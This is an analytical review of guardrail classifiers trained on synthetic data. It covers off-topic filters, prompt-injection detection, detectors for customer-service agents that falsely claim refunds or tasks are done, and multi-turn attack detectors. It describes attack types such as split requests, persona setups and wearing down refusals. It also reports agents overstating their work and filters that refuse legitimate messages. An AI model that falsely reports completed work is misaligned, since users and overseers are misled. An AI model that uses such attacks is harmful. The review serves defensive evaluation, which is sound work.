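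The model trained on Mixtral's version caught many more of the experts' distractors, but it also refused six times as many legitimate messages. This may be because Mixtral often labelled on-topic messages as distractors. Sreedhar and colleagues filtered out many of these errors, but the rest could have taught the model to refuse borderline requests. Distractors made up 11% of the user turns in this test. If only 1% of real messages were off-topic, about 60% of refusals by the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's version would be correct, compared with about 22% for the model trained on Mixtral's.

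The experts' distractors stayed closer to the conversation than the synthetic ones did. For example, after a chatbot that only books flights has confirmed a trip to Miami, a question about the best beaches nearby is off-topic but sounds like a natural next step, while a request for a good book abruptly changes the subject. Sreedhar and colleagues compared each distractor with the preceding turn and found that the experts' distractors were more similar to it. They concluded that synthetic distractors are less natural and easier to detect.

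The experts' distractors also broke different rules from the synthetic ones. When GPT-4o sorted the distractors by the kind of instruction they violated, two thirds of the synthetic ones strayed from the permitted subject, compared with one third of the experts'. Instructions about tone or style were broken by 4% of the synthetic distractors and 22.5% of the experts'. The synthetic training set therefore contains few examples of tone or style violations, and making its wording more natural would not add them. However, the experts were trying to write difficult distractors, so recall on ordinary customers' messages could be higher than 75%.

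NVIDIA later used the Mixtral version to train a classifier with 8 billion parameters, which reads the operator's instructions and the conversation and answers "on-topic" or "off-topic". *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, the model's documentation, reports strong results outside the original nine domains but recommends thorough testing there. It lists banking among the training domains in one place and describes it as absent from training in another. The banking test is evidence of transfer only if banking was absent.

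### A filter built before launch

The Singapore government's off-topic filter had to work for chatbots that did not exist yet. Chua and colleagues therefore treated the task as matching the user's message to the chatbot's system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Their classifier takes both as input and estimates the probability that the message is irrelevant to the prompt. To use it with a new chatbot, an operator only has to supply that chatbot's system prompt.

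Chua and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written description of the problem, and it produced each system prompt and its messages in a single response. To vary the results, they changed the requested length, inserted random seed words and showed GPT-4o different real system prompts as examples. Since GPT-4o wrote both the on-topic and off-topic messages, its style should give a classifier little help in telling them apart.

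Chua and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the pairs. One, based on RoBERTa, reads the two texts joined together. The other, based on a Jina embedding model with 33 million parameters, encodes the texts separately and then compares them. The first test used 17,201 pairs written by GPT-4o that were not in the training data. The second used JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. The researchers reasoned that a harmful request is off-topic for any sensible business chatbot, so they paired the harmful requests with randomly chosen synthetic system prompts.

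| Classifier | Test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, texts joined | GPT-4o's pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa, texts joined | JailbreakBench | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Jina, texts separate | GPT-4o's pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Jina, texts separate | JailbreakBench | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The RoBERTa classifier did slightly better than the Jina classifier on the synthetic test but clearly worse on JailbreakBench, so an operator choosing by the synthetic results would have picked the one that transferred less well. Testing on pairs from other language models did little to reveal this. Both classifiers kept a recall of 99% on 326 pairs from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On nearly 30,000 pairs from Llama 3.1, recall fell to 94% for RoBERTa and 90% for Jina, the reverse of their order on JailbreakBench.

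The false alarms on JailbreakBench are hard to interpret because a harmless request can still be off-topic, as a request for a travel article would be for a tax chatbot. If Chua and colleagues paired the harmless requests with random system prompts too, many of the supposed false alarms were correct under the filter's definition. The test also provides little evidence about near-topic questions like the one about Miami's beaches, because a request for help with a crime is clearly unrelated to most chatbots' jobs.

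According to GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails*, the agency trained a filter because general models prompted to detect off-topic messages wrongly flag many valid ones. On the synthetic test, a prompted GPT-4o mini had 99% recall and 95% precision, while RoBERTa had 99% for both. If half the test pairs were off-topic, those figures correspond to false-positive rates of about 5% for GPT-4o mini and 1% for RoBERTa. At those rates, if one message in 100 were off-topic, about 16% of GPT-4o mini's flags would be correct, compared with 50% of RoBERTa's.

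In a later account, Chua and colleagues report that the agency has used the filter internally since September 2024, usually with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. They advise operators to choose the threshold in a pilot with real users, then label a sample of live queries and retrain the filter on them to correct for biases in the synthetic data. GovTech offers the filter to public officers through Sentinel, a service that was in closed beta at the time. GovTech's product page, *Sentinel*, still labelled the service a proof of concept in May 2025. These accounts include no error rates for live queries, so they show that the method is practical before launch but not how many real off-topic messages the filter catches.

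### Real harmless queries and synthetic violations

Lakara and colleagues built two filters at JPMorgan and tested them on real queries. One detects prompt injection in a search engine for financial reports, and the other detects off-topic questions to a chatbot that answers common questions about a cash-management product. Their method, Fence, is modelled on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes and another learns to detect them. Fence, however, changes only the wording of a prompt and doesn't train a network until the training data is complete.

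The generator is a language model that receives real harmless queries and a written definition of the violation. It either writes new violating queries or alters the real ones to break the rule. A second language model, the discriminator, compares one real query with one synthetic query, decides which is real and explains why. It is not instructed to judge whether either query breaks the rule.

After each round, the program summarises the discriminator's reasons in two lists, one of features that made synthetic queries recognisable and one of features that made them pass as real. An optimiser then rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the first kind and encourage the second. The process stops after a set number of rounds or when the optimiser predicts no further benefit. The generator then uses the final prompt to produce the training violations.

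For the prompt-injection filter, Lakara and colleagues combined 500 harmless queries from the logs with 500 synthetic violations. Half of the violations were specific to the application and half were general attacks. For the off-topic filter, they used 250 harmless queries and 250 violations. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a generative model with a billion parameters, and Nomic-embed, an embedding model with a small classifier on top. For comparison, they prompted GPT-5.2 with instructions that another language model had written.

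All the test queries were real and labelled by people. The prompt-injection test has 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries. The published score is macro F1. The counts for the off-topic test are approximate. They are derived from the published accuracy and macro F1, and few other combinations of errors would produce both scores.

| Model | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic queries caught, of 46 | Harmless queries flagged, of 154 | Prompt injection: macro F1 |
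|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained on Fence data | 0.66 | 22 | 24 | 0.92 |
| Nomic-embed, fine-tuned | 0.54 | 9 | 17 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.45 | 2 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Gemma, before training | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| A program that always answers "safe" | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The last two rows match because Gemma had not learned either task before training. On the prompt-injection test, always answering "safe" gives an F1 of 2 × 467 / (2 × 467 + 114) = 0.89 on the safe class and zero on the unsafe one, so macro F1 is 0.89 / 2 = 0.45. The accuracy is 467/581 = 0.80, the same as Gemma's before training. For the off-topic filter, training would look useless if judged only by accuracy, which fell from 0.77 to 0.76. The trained Gemma found about 22 off-topic queries but also raised about 24 false alarms.

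Training turned a model that could not detect prompt injection into a usable filter, which made about 29 mistakes on 581 queries. The off-topic filter missed about half of the off-topic queries and flagged roughly one harmless query in six, too many for a filter that blocks what it flags. The test had so few off-topic queries that the 95% margin of error on the filter's recall is about 14 percentage points either way, but even the top of that range would be too low for a reliable filter.

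GPT-5.2's errors suggest that its prompts were partly to blame. On the off-topic test, it was too permissive, flagging about 4% of the off-topic queries and 8% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts were no use for telling the two apart. On prompt injection, it was too strict. Judging by its scores, it caught between 82% and 96% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 22% to 27% of harmless queries. It may have been applying different definitions from the people who labelled the data. JPMorgan's definition of an injection can include asking a banking chatbot for computer code or for an answer in a language it is not supposed to use, neither of which is an attack in the usual sense.

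Lakara and colleagues used a machine-written prompt so that their own prompt-writing skill would not affect the comparison. That is fair as an experiment, but an operator would revise a prompt that caught two of 46 off-topic queries. Uber's prompted filter improved greatly after such a revision. The results therefore show that fine-tuning beat one unrevised prompt for GPT-5.2, but it is unclear how fine-tuning would compare with a carefully revised one.

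### Why off-topic requests are harder to catch than attacks

Attacks tend to have recognisable content, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions or a request for someone else's data. An off-topic request can be about anything, and its wording may not be suspicious. Pal and colleagues found the same gap at Uber. Their prompted model, given the same general description, caught 92.6% of attacks but only 57.3% of off-topic messages.

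When the model was given a list of forbidden requests instead of permitted ones, it still caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of off-topic messages. Adding the forbidden list to the permitted one raised the off-topic figure from 93.5% to 96.8%, but also raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. No list of forbidden topics can cover everything outside a chatbot's job. Training on 250 synthetic off-topic queries has a similar weakness, because they sample only a small part of what users might ask. The permitted topics of a cash-management chatbot, by contrast, could fit in a short description.

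Off-topic requests are especially hard to catch when they resemble the chatbot's normal work. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave 20 open models the instructions for 21 specialised chatbots and tested whether each would refuse questions outside its job. The plainly off-topic questions came from an exam-style benchmark. A Llama model then rewrote each question to look like a request within the chatbot's domain, without changing what it asked for. On average, the models refused 88% of the plain questions and 29% of the disguised ones. The largest Qwen3 model refused 99% of the plain questions but also only 29% of the disguised ones.

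Greater caution raised the refusal rate for both disguised and legitimate questions. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but also 27% of the legitimate ones. Lei and colleagues tested chatbots that had to screen questions themselves, not separate filters. Few customers would disguise an exam question as a banking query, so the result is more relevant to users who want free work from the chatbot than to those who innocently ask about a related product.

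Low error rates still seem possible on live traffic. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's live system blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and misses fewer than 2% of those it should block. To measure these errors, Uber has a stronger model judge each sampled message without seeing the filter's decision. Reviewers then settle disagreements between the two and check a sample of the agreements. The live false-block rate is lower than the 3.6% on the benchmark, which contains many deliberately difficult requests borrowed from other chatbots. But the published figures combine attacks with off-topic messages, so a low overall miss rate could hide poor off-topic detection if most of the messages that should be blocked are easy attacks.

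### Realism and the risk of a shortcut

Lakara and colleagues tested whether Fence's repeated rewriting was worth the effort by generating a second set of violations in a single pass, with no discriminator or optimiser. They kept the amount of training data and the class balance the same.

| Training violations | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Prompt injection: macro F1 | Prompt injection: accuracy |
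|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fence process | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Single pass | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Judging from the scores, the off-topic filter caught about two of the 46 off-topic queries when trained on single-pass data, compared with 22 after the full process. That improvement is far too large to be chance, but false alarms also rose from about 11 to 24. The gain was smaller for prompt injection, where errors fell from about 46 to 29. Attacks may keep their telltale phrases even in crude synthetic text, while a crude off-topic query is probably much further from the chatbot's subject than anything a real user would ask.

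Lakara and colleagues attribute the improvement to more realistic data. But the discriminator's feedback could have changed the queries' topics as well as their style, since a query about a very remote topic is easy to identify as synthetic. If so, the generator learned to write off-topic queries that are close to the allowed topic, like the expert-written distractors that proved difficult in CantTalkAboutThis. The published comparison does not separate the effects of topic and style, but an experiment that changed only the style would.

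In Fence's training data, every harmless query is real and every violation is synthetic, so a classifier can also learn to detect machine-written text instead of violations. Such a classifier would label almost all live traffic safe, because people write the off-topic queries there too. The single-pass off-topic filter behaved much like this, but it raised about 11 false alarms on human-written queries, so it was not relying on authorship alone.

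Fence's discriminator shows how easily harmful intent can be confused with synthetic authorship. Lakara and colleagues at first let the optimiser rewrite the discriminator's prompt as well as the generator's. The original prompt limited the discriminator to language patterns and coherence. After one rewrite, the prompt equated real queries with safe ones and synthetic queries with harmful ones, and included an instruction to look for harmful intent. The new prompt works on this data because all the real queries are safe and all the synthetic ones are harmful, but the discriminator stops giving useful feedback on realism. The team kept the discriminator's prompt fixed from then on.

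A classifier trained on this data can use synthetic style to detect harm, just as a discriminator can use harm to detect synthetic text. Fence reduces this risk by removing the signs of machine writing that the discriminator can find, but a fine-tuned classifier may pick up others. A language model comparing two queries at a time could easily miss a slight preference for certain sentence lengths that becomes obvious over 500 examples. The validation data, which Lakara and colleagues used to choose the best version of each model during training, would not have revealed the problem either. It also contained synthetic violations, so a version that relied on the shortcut could have scored well.

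An operator can check for the shortcut by having the generator write harmless queries and running the trained filter on them. If the filter flags many more of these than of real harmless queries, it has probably learned to recognise the generator's style. Adding some synthetic harmless queries to the training data would weaken the link between authorship and label. Chua and colleagues' method already does this because GPT-4o writes both classes, and CONSCENDI does it by generating harmless counterparts to its violations. However, both methods lack the real examples of legitimate questions that JPMorgan's logs can supply. Training on real and synthetic harmless queries together would keep that advantage, but the violations would still all be synthetic until someone had found and labelled enough real ones.

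## From airline to retail: detectors of false claims that a task is done

A customer-service agent can also break a rule by reporting work it has not done. Such a report contains no suspicious wording, because "your refund has been processed" is what the agent should write when it is true. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, trained detectors for these false claims and tested them on a business missing from their training data. When Sreedhar and colleagues left banking out of their training data, their models still caught over 99% of the synthetic distractors in banking. Advani's detectors did much worse on a new business, although part of the drop may come from how the tests were built.

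### False success in tau2-bench

In one of Advani's examples, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of either. Advani calls it false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows otherwise. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

The conversations come from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents (Barres, Dong and colleagues, *τ²-Bench*, 2025). A language model plays the customer and follows a written scenario. The agent has to obey the company's policy and can use software tools to read and change the company's records. When the conversation ends, a program decides whether the agent succeeded. For the airline and the retailer, it mainly compares the final database with the one that correct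 handling would have produced. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, including a simulated phone, and the program checks whether the fault is gone.

Advani collected 9,876 conversations by agents from eight model families. The airline and retail counts of false successes below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Business | Tasks | Conversations | True successes | Failures | False successes |
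|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 1,797 | 1,404 | 393 | about 180 |
| Retail | 115 | 4,029 | 3,134 | 895 | about 420 |
| Telecom | 114 | 4,050 | 3,608 | 442 | 15 |
| All | 279 | 9,876 | 8,146 | 1,730 | 616 |

Advani separated false successes from other failures by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 contained only a claim and 753 only an admission. The other 361 contained both or neither, and Advani left them out. Human labels agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of a sample of 200 that also excluded these ambiguous cases.

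False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Newer agents still overstate their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

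### Three detectors and four splits

A conversation can end with the same confident message whether or not the task was done. The detectors can't query the database to check, so they have to learn which claims tend to be false.

Two of the detectors use counts of words and two-word phrases, with extra weight for terms that few conversations contain. Logistic regression gives each term a single weight and adds the weights up. The boosted-tree detector has 300 small decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the counts. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The third is DeBERTa, a language model with 184 million parameters that takes word order into account. Advani fine-tuned it on the same labels.

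Advani divided the conversations into training and test sets in four ways. The random split puts 15% of them in the test set. Since the corpus has about 35 conversations per task, nearly every task appears in both sets. The unseen-task split prevents this by keeping all conversations about a task in the same set. The unseen-model split holds out one family of agents at a time, and the unseen-business split holds out one business. The table gives AUROC for detectors that read the closing message.

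| Test set | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Unseen agent model, average of eight | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Unseen tasks, average of five splits | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Unseen business: airline | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Unseen business: retail | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Unseen business: average of the two | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

DeBERTa has no advantage over counting words in any of these tests. Logistic regression leads by about 2 points on unseen tasks, but the boosted trees' score varied by about that much between splits.

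Testing on an agent model that was not in the training data made little difference, although the tasks in that test were also in the training data. Detectors scored lowest when Qwen3-Max-Thinking was the held-out family, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85. Performance fell further with a new generation of models. Detectors that Advani trained on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet conversations from the benchmark's 2024 version reached an AUROC of at most 0.73 on the newer corpus. The benchmark had changed as well as the agents, but an operator who upgrades its agent should still retest the detector.

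### How much of the drop comes from the new business

Advani attributes the drop between airline and retail to vocabulary, since the detectors rely on words, names and tool formats specific to one business. Removing names left logistic regression at 0.69 and raised the boosted trees only from 0.66 to 0.68, so Advani concludes that the vocabulary differences go beyond names.

The same word can also predict different outcomes in different businesses. "Refund of" is among the boosted trees' most important phrases. If the airline's policy forbids many of the refunds that customers request, an agent that announces a refund there has often made a mistake. A retailer gives refunds for ordinary returns, so the same announcement would usually be true. A detector trained on airline data would then be wrong about refunds at the retailer, even though the word appeared in its training data. Advani did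 not test this, but it would explain why removing names failed.

The telecom conversations also make the size of the drop less certain than it appears in the table. Telecom supplies 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones. A program that gave every telecom conversation the same low score and every other conversation the same higher score would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on the whole corpus. In 43% of random pairs of one false and one true success, the false one would come from the airline or retailer and the true one from telecom, so the program would rank them correctly. Almost all the other pairs would be ties, which count as half.

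This easy distinction raises scores in the random, unseen-model and unseen-task tests, but not in the airline and retail tests, which each contain only one business. If the detectors separated telecom perfectly in the unseen-task test, their AUROC on the remaining conversations could be as low as 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.68 for the other two. Moving to a new business would then lower AUROC by only 1 to 3 points, rather than the 15 to 17 implied by the table. The real drop is probably somewhere in between. Testing on unseen tasks within a single business would give a fairer baseline, but Advani reports no such test.

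An AUROC below 0.71 is a problem for an operator whatever its cause, because the detector often ranks true claims above false ones and changing the threshold can't change that order. The evidence also covers only one airline and one retailer. They share a benchmark, a format for tool calls and the same eight families of agents, so two unrelated companies could differ more.

### Repair with 50 to 100 examples per class

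Advani next added a few labelled conversations from the new business to the training data and tested on the rest of that business's conversations.

| Added examples per class | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

With 100 examples per class, logistic regression came close to its score on unseen tasks, while the boosted trees fell almost to chance. The boosted trees had led on the random split, so an operator who chose a detector by that result would have picked the one that these examples could not repair.

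Earlier research partly explains this. Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, compared the two methods on 36 datasets while increasing the amount of training data. Logistic regression tended to do better with small training sets and trees with large ones. Logistic regression also did better where the two classes were hard to separate, as they are here.

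Logistic regression can only add up weights, so it misses cases where a phrase matters only in combination with another. This rigidity is called bias, and it limits accuracy however much data there is. But logistic regression also has low variance, meaning that the fitted model changes little from one small sample to the next. Fifty false successes from a retailer can raise the weight of a word like "exchange" while leaving the weights of more general phrases mostly intact. A decision tree keeps splitting its examples into smaller groups, so its later splits rest on few examples and can reflect coincidences. It may split on a retail word that happens to separate the new examples, and then send hundreds of test conversations down the wrong branch.

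Advani likewise says that the trees overfit to the small target set. High variance explains why they would gain less than logistic regression, but it does not fully explain why they got worse, since they kept all their original training data. The mix of added examples may have contributed, because half were false successes, compared with less than an eighth of the original training data. The trees could have learned that retail words in general are a sign of false success, which does not help rank one retail conversation against another.

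Logistic regression may improve less in practice. Advani does not describe separating tasks in this test, and 200 added conversations are enough to include most of the airline's 50 tasks. Some of the gain could therefore come from recognising those tasks again, as in the random split. The appendix also describes the second class of added examples as honest failures, although the detectors are meant to separate false successes from true ones. If that description is accurate, adding true successes instead might give a different result.

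Advani did not repeat the experiment with DeBERTa or train a detector on the retailer's examples alone. Without that last comparison, it is unclear whether the airline data contributed anything once the retailer had 100 examples of each class.

The labels also take work to collect. About one in ten airline and retail conversations in the corpus is a false success, so finding 100 of them would mean checking about 1,000 conversations against the company's records. The search would take longer for agents that fail less often.

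### Prompted judges

A prompted model needs no labels from the new business, so it would be the obvious alternative if it worked. Advani asked five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were, using five prompts per model on about 300 conversations. The best AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was missing. With the full conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 and GPT-4o scored 0.49.

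Advani's explanation is that the judges take confident wording as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated conversations 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete when the agent claimed completion than when it admitted failure. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that admits failure usually has failed. Stronger evidence is that removing the closing message improved four of the five judges.

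Giving the judges the list of expected actions did not help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 with it, which is surprisingly low for what should be a simple comparison. Errors in the benchmark's own verdicts may partly explain the low score.

Advani also compared the boosted trees with the best judge as ways to choose conversations for human review. When each flagged 10% of conversations, the boosted trees found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. However, their test sets had very different shares of false successes. That share equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall, which gives about 7% for the boosted trees (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72) and about 45% for the judge (0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13). When 45% of conversations are false successes, even a perfect judge can find only 22% of them by flagging 10% of conversations.

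On the same conversations, the detector's AUROC was 0.83 and the judge's was 0.64, so the detector is better, though by less than the review figures imply. It is also faster, taking about a millisecond per conversation compared with the judge's four seconds. Its lead depends on having training data from the business where it is used. On an unseen business, the detectors scored 0.66 to 0.70, hardly better than the judge's 0.64, although those scores come from different test sets.

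Newer judges with better instructions can do much better. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra compare coding agents' reports with the records of their work. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. A guided version that extracted each claim, looked for matching evidence and checked for known kinds of misreporting caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. These figures are not directly comparable with Advani's, because coding reports differ from customer-service conversations and the test scored individual claims, but they are a good reason to try a current model with a guided prompt before collecting labels for a new detector.

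### Faulty verdicts and simulated customers

Every label in Advani's corpus depends on the benchmark's verdict, which is sometimes wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 retail verdicts from tau2-bench and found 11 errors, eight of which were real successes marked as failures. In one published example, an agent correctly gave $708 as the cost of a customer's remaining flights, but the benchmark's answer was $1,628, which included flights the customer was cancelling.

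In such a case, an agent that truthfully reports a finished task would count as a false success. If the same error rate applied to Advani's retail conversations, nearly 290 of the 895 failures would be real successes. This estimate is very rough, because the audit covered a single agent model and found only eight such cases. Unclear tasks can also make a truthful report look false. According to *SABER* (2025), an audit of the older tau-bench, retail tasks often omit details such as which of several credit cards the customer wants to use. An agent that picks a different card can report the payment truthfully and still fail the task.

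Faulty tasks can also inflate the random-split scores. If a task's expected answer is wrong, competent agents will keep failing it, and a detector trained on the task can learn to flag it. This may be one reason scores fell on unseen tasks.

The simulated customers make mistakes as well. Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 40% of the retail conversations they checked, and critical errors in 12%. A customer who asks for the wrong item can cause a failure that the agent cannot notice. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in tasks from the older benchmark and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative and less likely to push back when the agent made an error. A real customer who disputes a refund may make the agent check again and withdraw its claim, so the number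 of false successes and the wording around them could change after launch.

For claims about records, an operator can avoid much of the transfer problem by checking the database directly. A program can look for a $686 refund on the customer's account whether the company sells flights or shoes. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a program that read the software's final state with a language-model judge on 120 tasks in which agents operated computer software. The program agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed on 95. A database check needs a connection to each company's records, and confirming that a refund exists doesn't show that the customer was entitled to it.

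## Attack detectors moved from synthetic to human conversations

A database check can confirm whether a refund exists, but it can't detect a customer working towards a forbidden request through a series of harmless-looking messages. For example, someone might ask a company's chatbot which department an employee works in, then where that department sits, then when its staff leave for the day. A filter that scores each message separately could pass all three, so some developers build detectors that score the whole conversation. Because they have few recorded attacks to train on, they generate synthetic ones, and often generate the harmless conversations too.

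On human conversations, such a detector can suffer either of the failures that Zhang and colleagues distinguished, a misplaced threshold or a collapsed ranking.

### Training on synthetic eight-turn attacks

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) trained CRA-Net, a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters, on synthetic conversations only. The network receives a few measurements of each turn rather than the text, and updates its risk score as the conversation goes on. The three main measurements are how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much the chatbot has disclosed about particular people, organisations and places, and whether it is refusing less often.

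The training conversations come from templates, and each has eight user messages. Every attack is paired with a harmless conversation of the same length on a similar topic, so a detector should not be able to tell them apart by length or topic. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight paraphrases of each template sentence to vary the wording.

For the outside test, Mishra and colleagues used 750 attacks from CoSafe, a public collection, and 222 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Every conversation in the test has three user messages. In CoSafe's own data, the attacks have three user messages and the other conversations have one, so a program could have separated them perfectly by counting messages.

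| Detector | Trained on the synthetic attacks? | AUROC, outside test | False positives at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the three main measurements | No | 0.063 | 98.7% |
| Small network that ignores the order of turns | Yes | 0.491 | 86.5% |
| CRA-Net | Yes | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| CRA-Net, discouraged from learning attack types | Yes | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | No | 0.695 | 100% |
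| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | No | 0.997 | 100% |

Mishra and colleagues go too far in describing the attacks as human-written and in concluding that CRA-Net's score of 0.919 closes the gap between synthetic and real data. The score looks like good evidence that synthetic training transfers, especially as the simpler combinations of similar measurements scored at chance or far below it.

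GPT-4 probably wrote most of the text in the attacks. According to *CoSafe* (2024), which introduced the collection, GPT-4 expanded single prompts into dialogues that end with the harmful question, worded to refer to its subject only indirectly. CRA-Net therefore moved from templates paraphrased by one language model to dialogues expanded by another. The harmless conversations in the test did come from real users.

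This creates a second problem, because the attacks and the harmless chats come from different collections. Any difference between the collections can help a detector, whether or not it is related to harm. The weighted sum shows how large the differences are. Its AUROC of 0.063 means it scored the harmless chat above the attack in about 94% of pairs. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.937, higher than both versions of CRA-Net, without any training.

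Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test and attributed the reversed ranking to how ShareGPT users change topic. But a detector that used only topic change scored 0.616 on the outside test, slightly better than chance, so its ranking was not reversed. The disclosure measurement is a more likely cause because it rises whenever a chat mentions many people and places. CRA-Net also receives this measurement and the length of each reply, which could differ between the collections. It may have learned from the synthetic data to use these measurements in the direction that happens to work here.

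CRA-Net's results on unfamiliar types of synthetic attack add to the doubt. Mishra and colleagues trained it on four types at a time and tested it on the fifth.

| Type of attack missing from training | AUROC on that type |
|---|---|
| Wearing down the chatbot's refusals | 1.00 |
| Setting up a fictional persona first | 0.75 |
| Hiding a request among long harmless messages | 0.64 |
| Collecting facts about one person or asset | 0.42 |
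| Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts | 0.34 |

The harmless twins in this test come from the same generator as the attacks, so a detector can't rely on differences between collections to tell them apart. CRA-Net ranked two of the five unfamiliar attack types below their harmless twins. It may do well on CoSafe because those attacks resemble a type it handles well. If not, something besides the attacks is probably helping it, since a detector that fails on new attacks from its own generator should not do so well on attacks from another source. A fairer test on CoSafe would take the harmless conversations from the same source as the attacks.

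Training on more attack types helped. For three types, each left out of training in turn, CRA-Net's AUROC on the missing type averaged 0.38 when it trained on the other two and 0.59 when it trained on four others. An operator who generates attacks before launch would do better to add new types than to write more examples of the old ones.

### An easy synthetic test

Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on the synthetic conversations and 0.695 on the outside test. It wasn't trained on the synthetic set, so overfitting to synthetic text can't explain the drop. The synthetic test was much easier. GPT-4o-mini, given the whole conversation and a prompt, scored 1.000 on it. As with the human test sets in Mazza and Levi's experiment, a drop in a fine-tuned detector's score is hard to interpret without knowing how far a model not trained on the synthetic data drops on the same two tests.

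Part of Llama Guard's drop may come from how the labels define an attack. They mark a conversation as an attack even if the chatbot refused or answered harmlessly. One model tested in *CoSafe* gave harmful replies in only 39.4% of the dialogues, and a guard model could reasonably call some of the rest safe. Llama Guard's false-positive rate of 100% at 90% recall also looks worse than it is. If a model answers only yes or no, an AUROC of 0.695 means that its recall exceeds its false-positive rate by 39 percentage points. The only threshold that reaches 90% recall would then be one that flags everything.

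Qwen3Guard's two published figures contradict each other, so the same explanation doesn't work for it. A detector that has to flag every harmless chat to reach 90% recall cannot have an AUROC above 0.95, but Qwen3Guard's is reported as 0.997. If that AUROC is correct, a general guard model with no training on these attacks ranked them better than the detector built for the purpose. Mishra and colleagues recommend Qwen3Guard to operators who can accept a delay of about a second per conversation, and CRA-Net for scoring every turn as it arrives. Even there, CRA-Net's speed advantage is modest, because computing its measurements took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, while Llama Guard processed a whole transcript in 84 milliseconds.

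### A threshold set on synthetic harmless chats

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested more cleanly how synthetic data affects a threshold. They kept the detector and the attacks the same and changed only the harmless conversations. The attacks were 537 conversations that people wrote to get past a model's safeguards.

Sheta and colleagues' detector extends GradSafe, a method for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's text with a reply that begins "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient of known unsafe prompts. Using Llama 3.1 8B, Sheta and colleagues scored every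 run of three consecutive user messages this way and used the highest score for the whole conversation.

The synthetic set had 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. The real set had 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs from a public chatbot. Sheta and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the synthetic set, then applied it to both sets.

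| Harmless conversations | AUROC | False-positive rate at the synthetic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 183 synthetic | 0.984 | 8.7% |
| 2,000 from WildChat | 0.761 | 90.9% |

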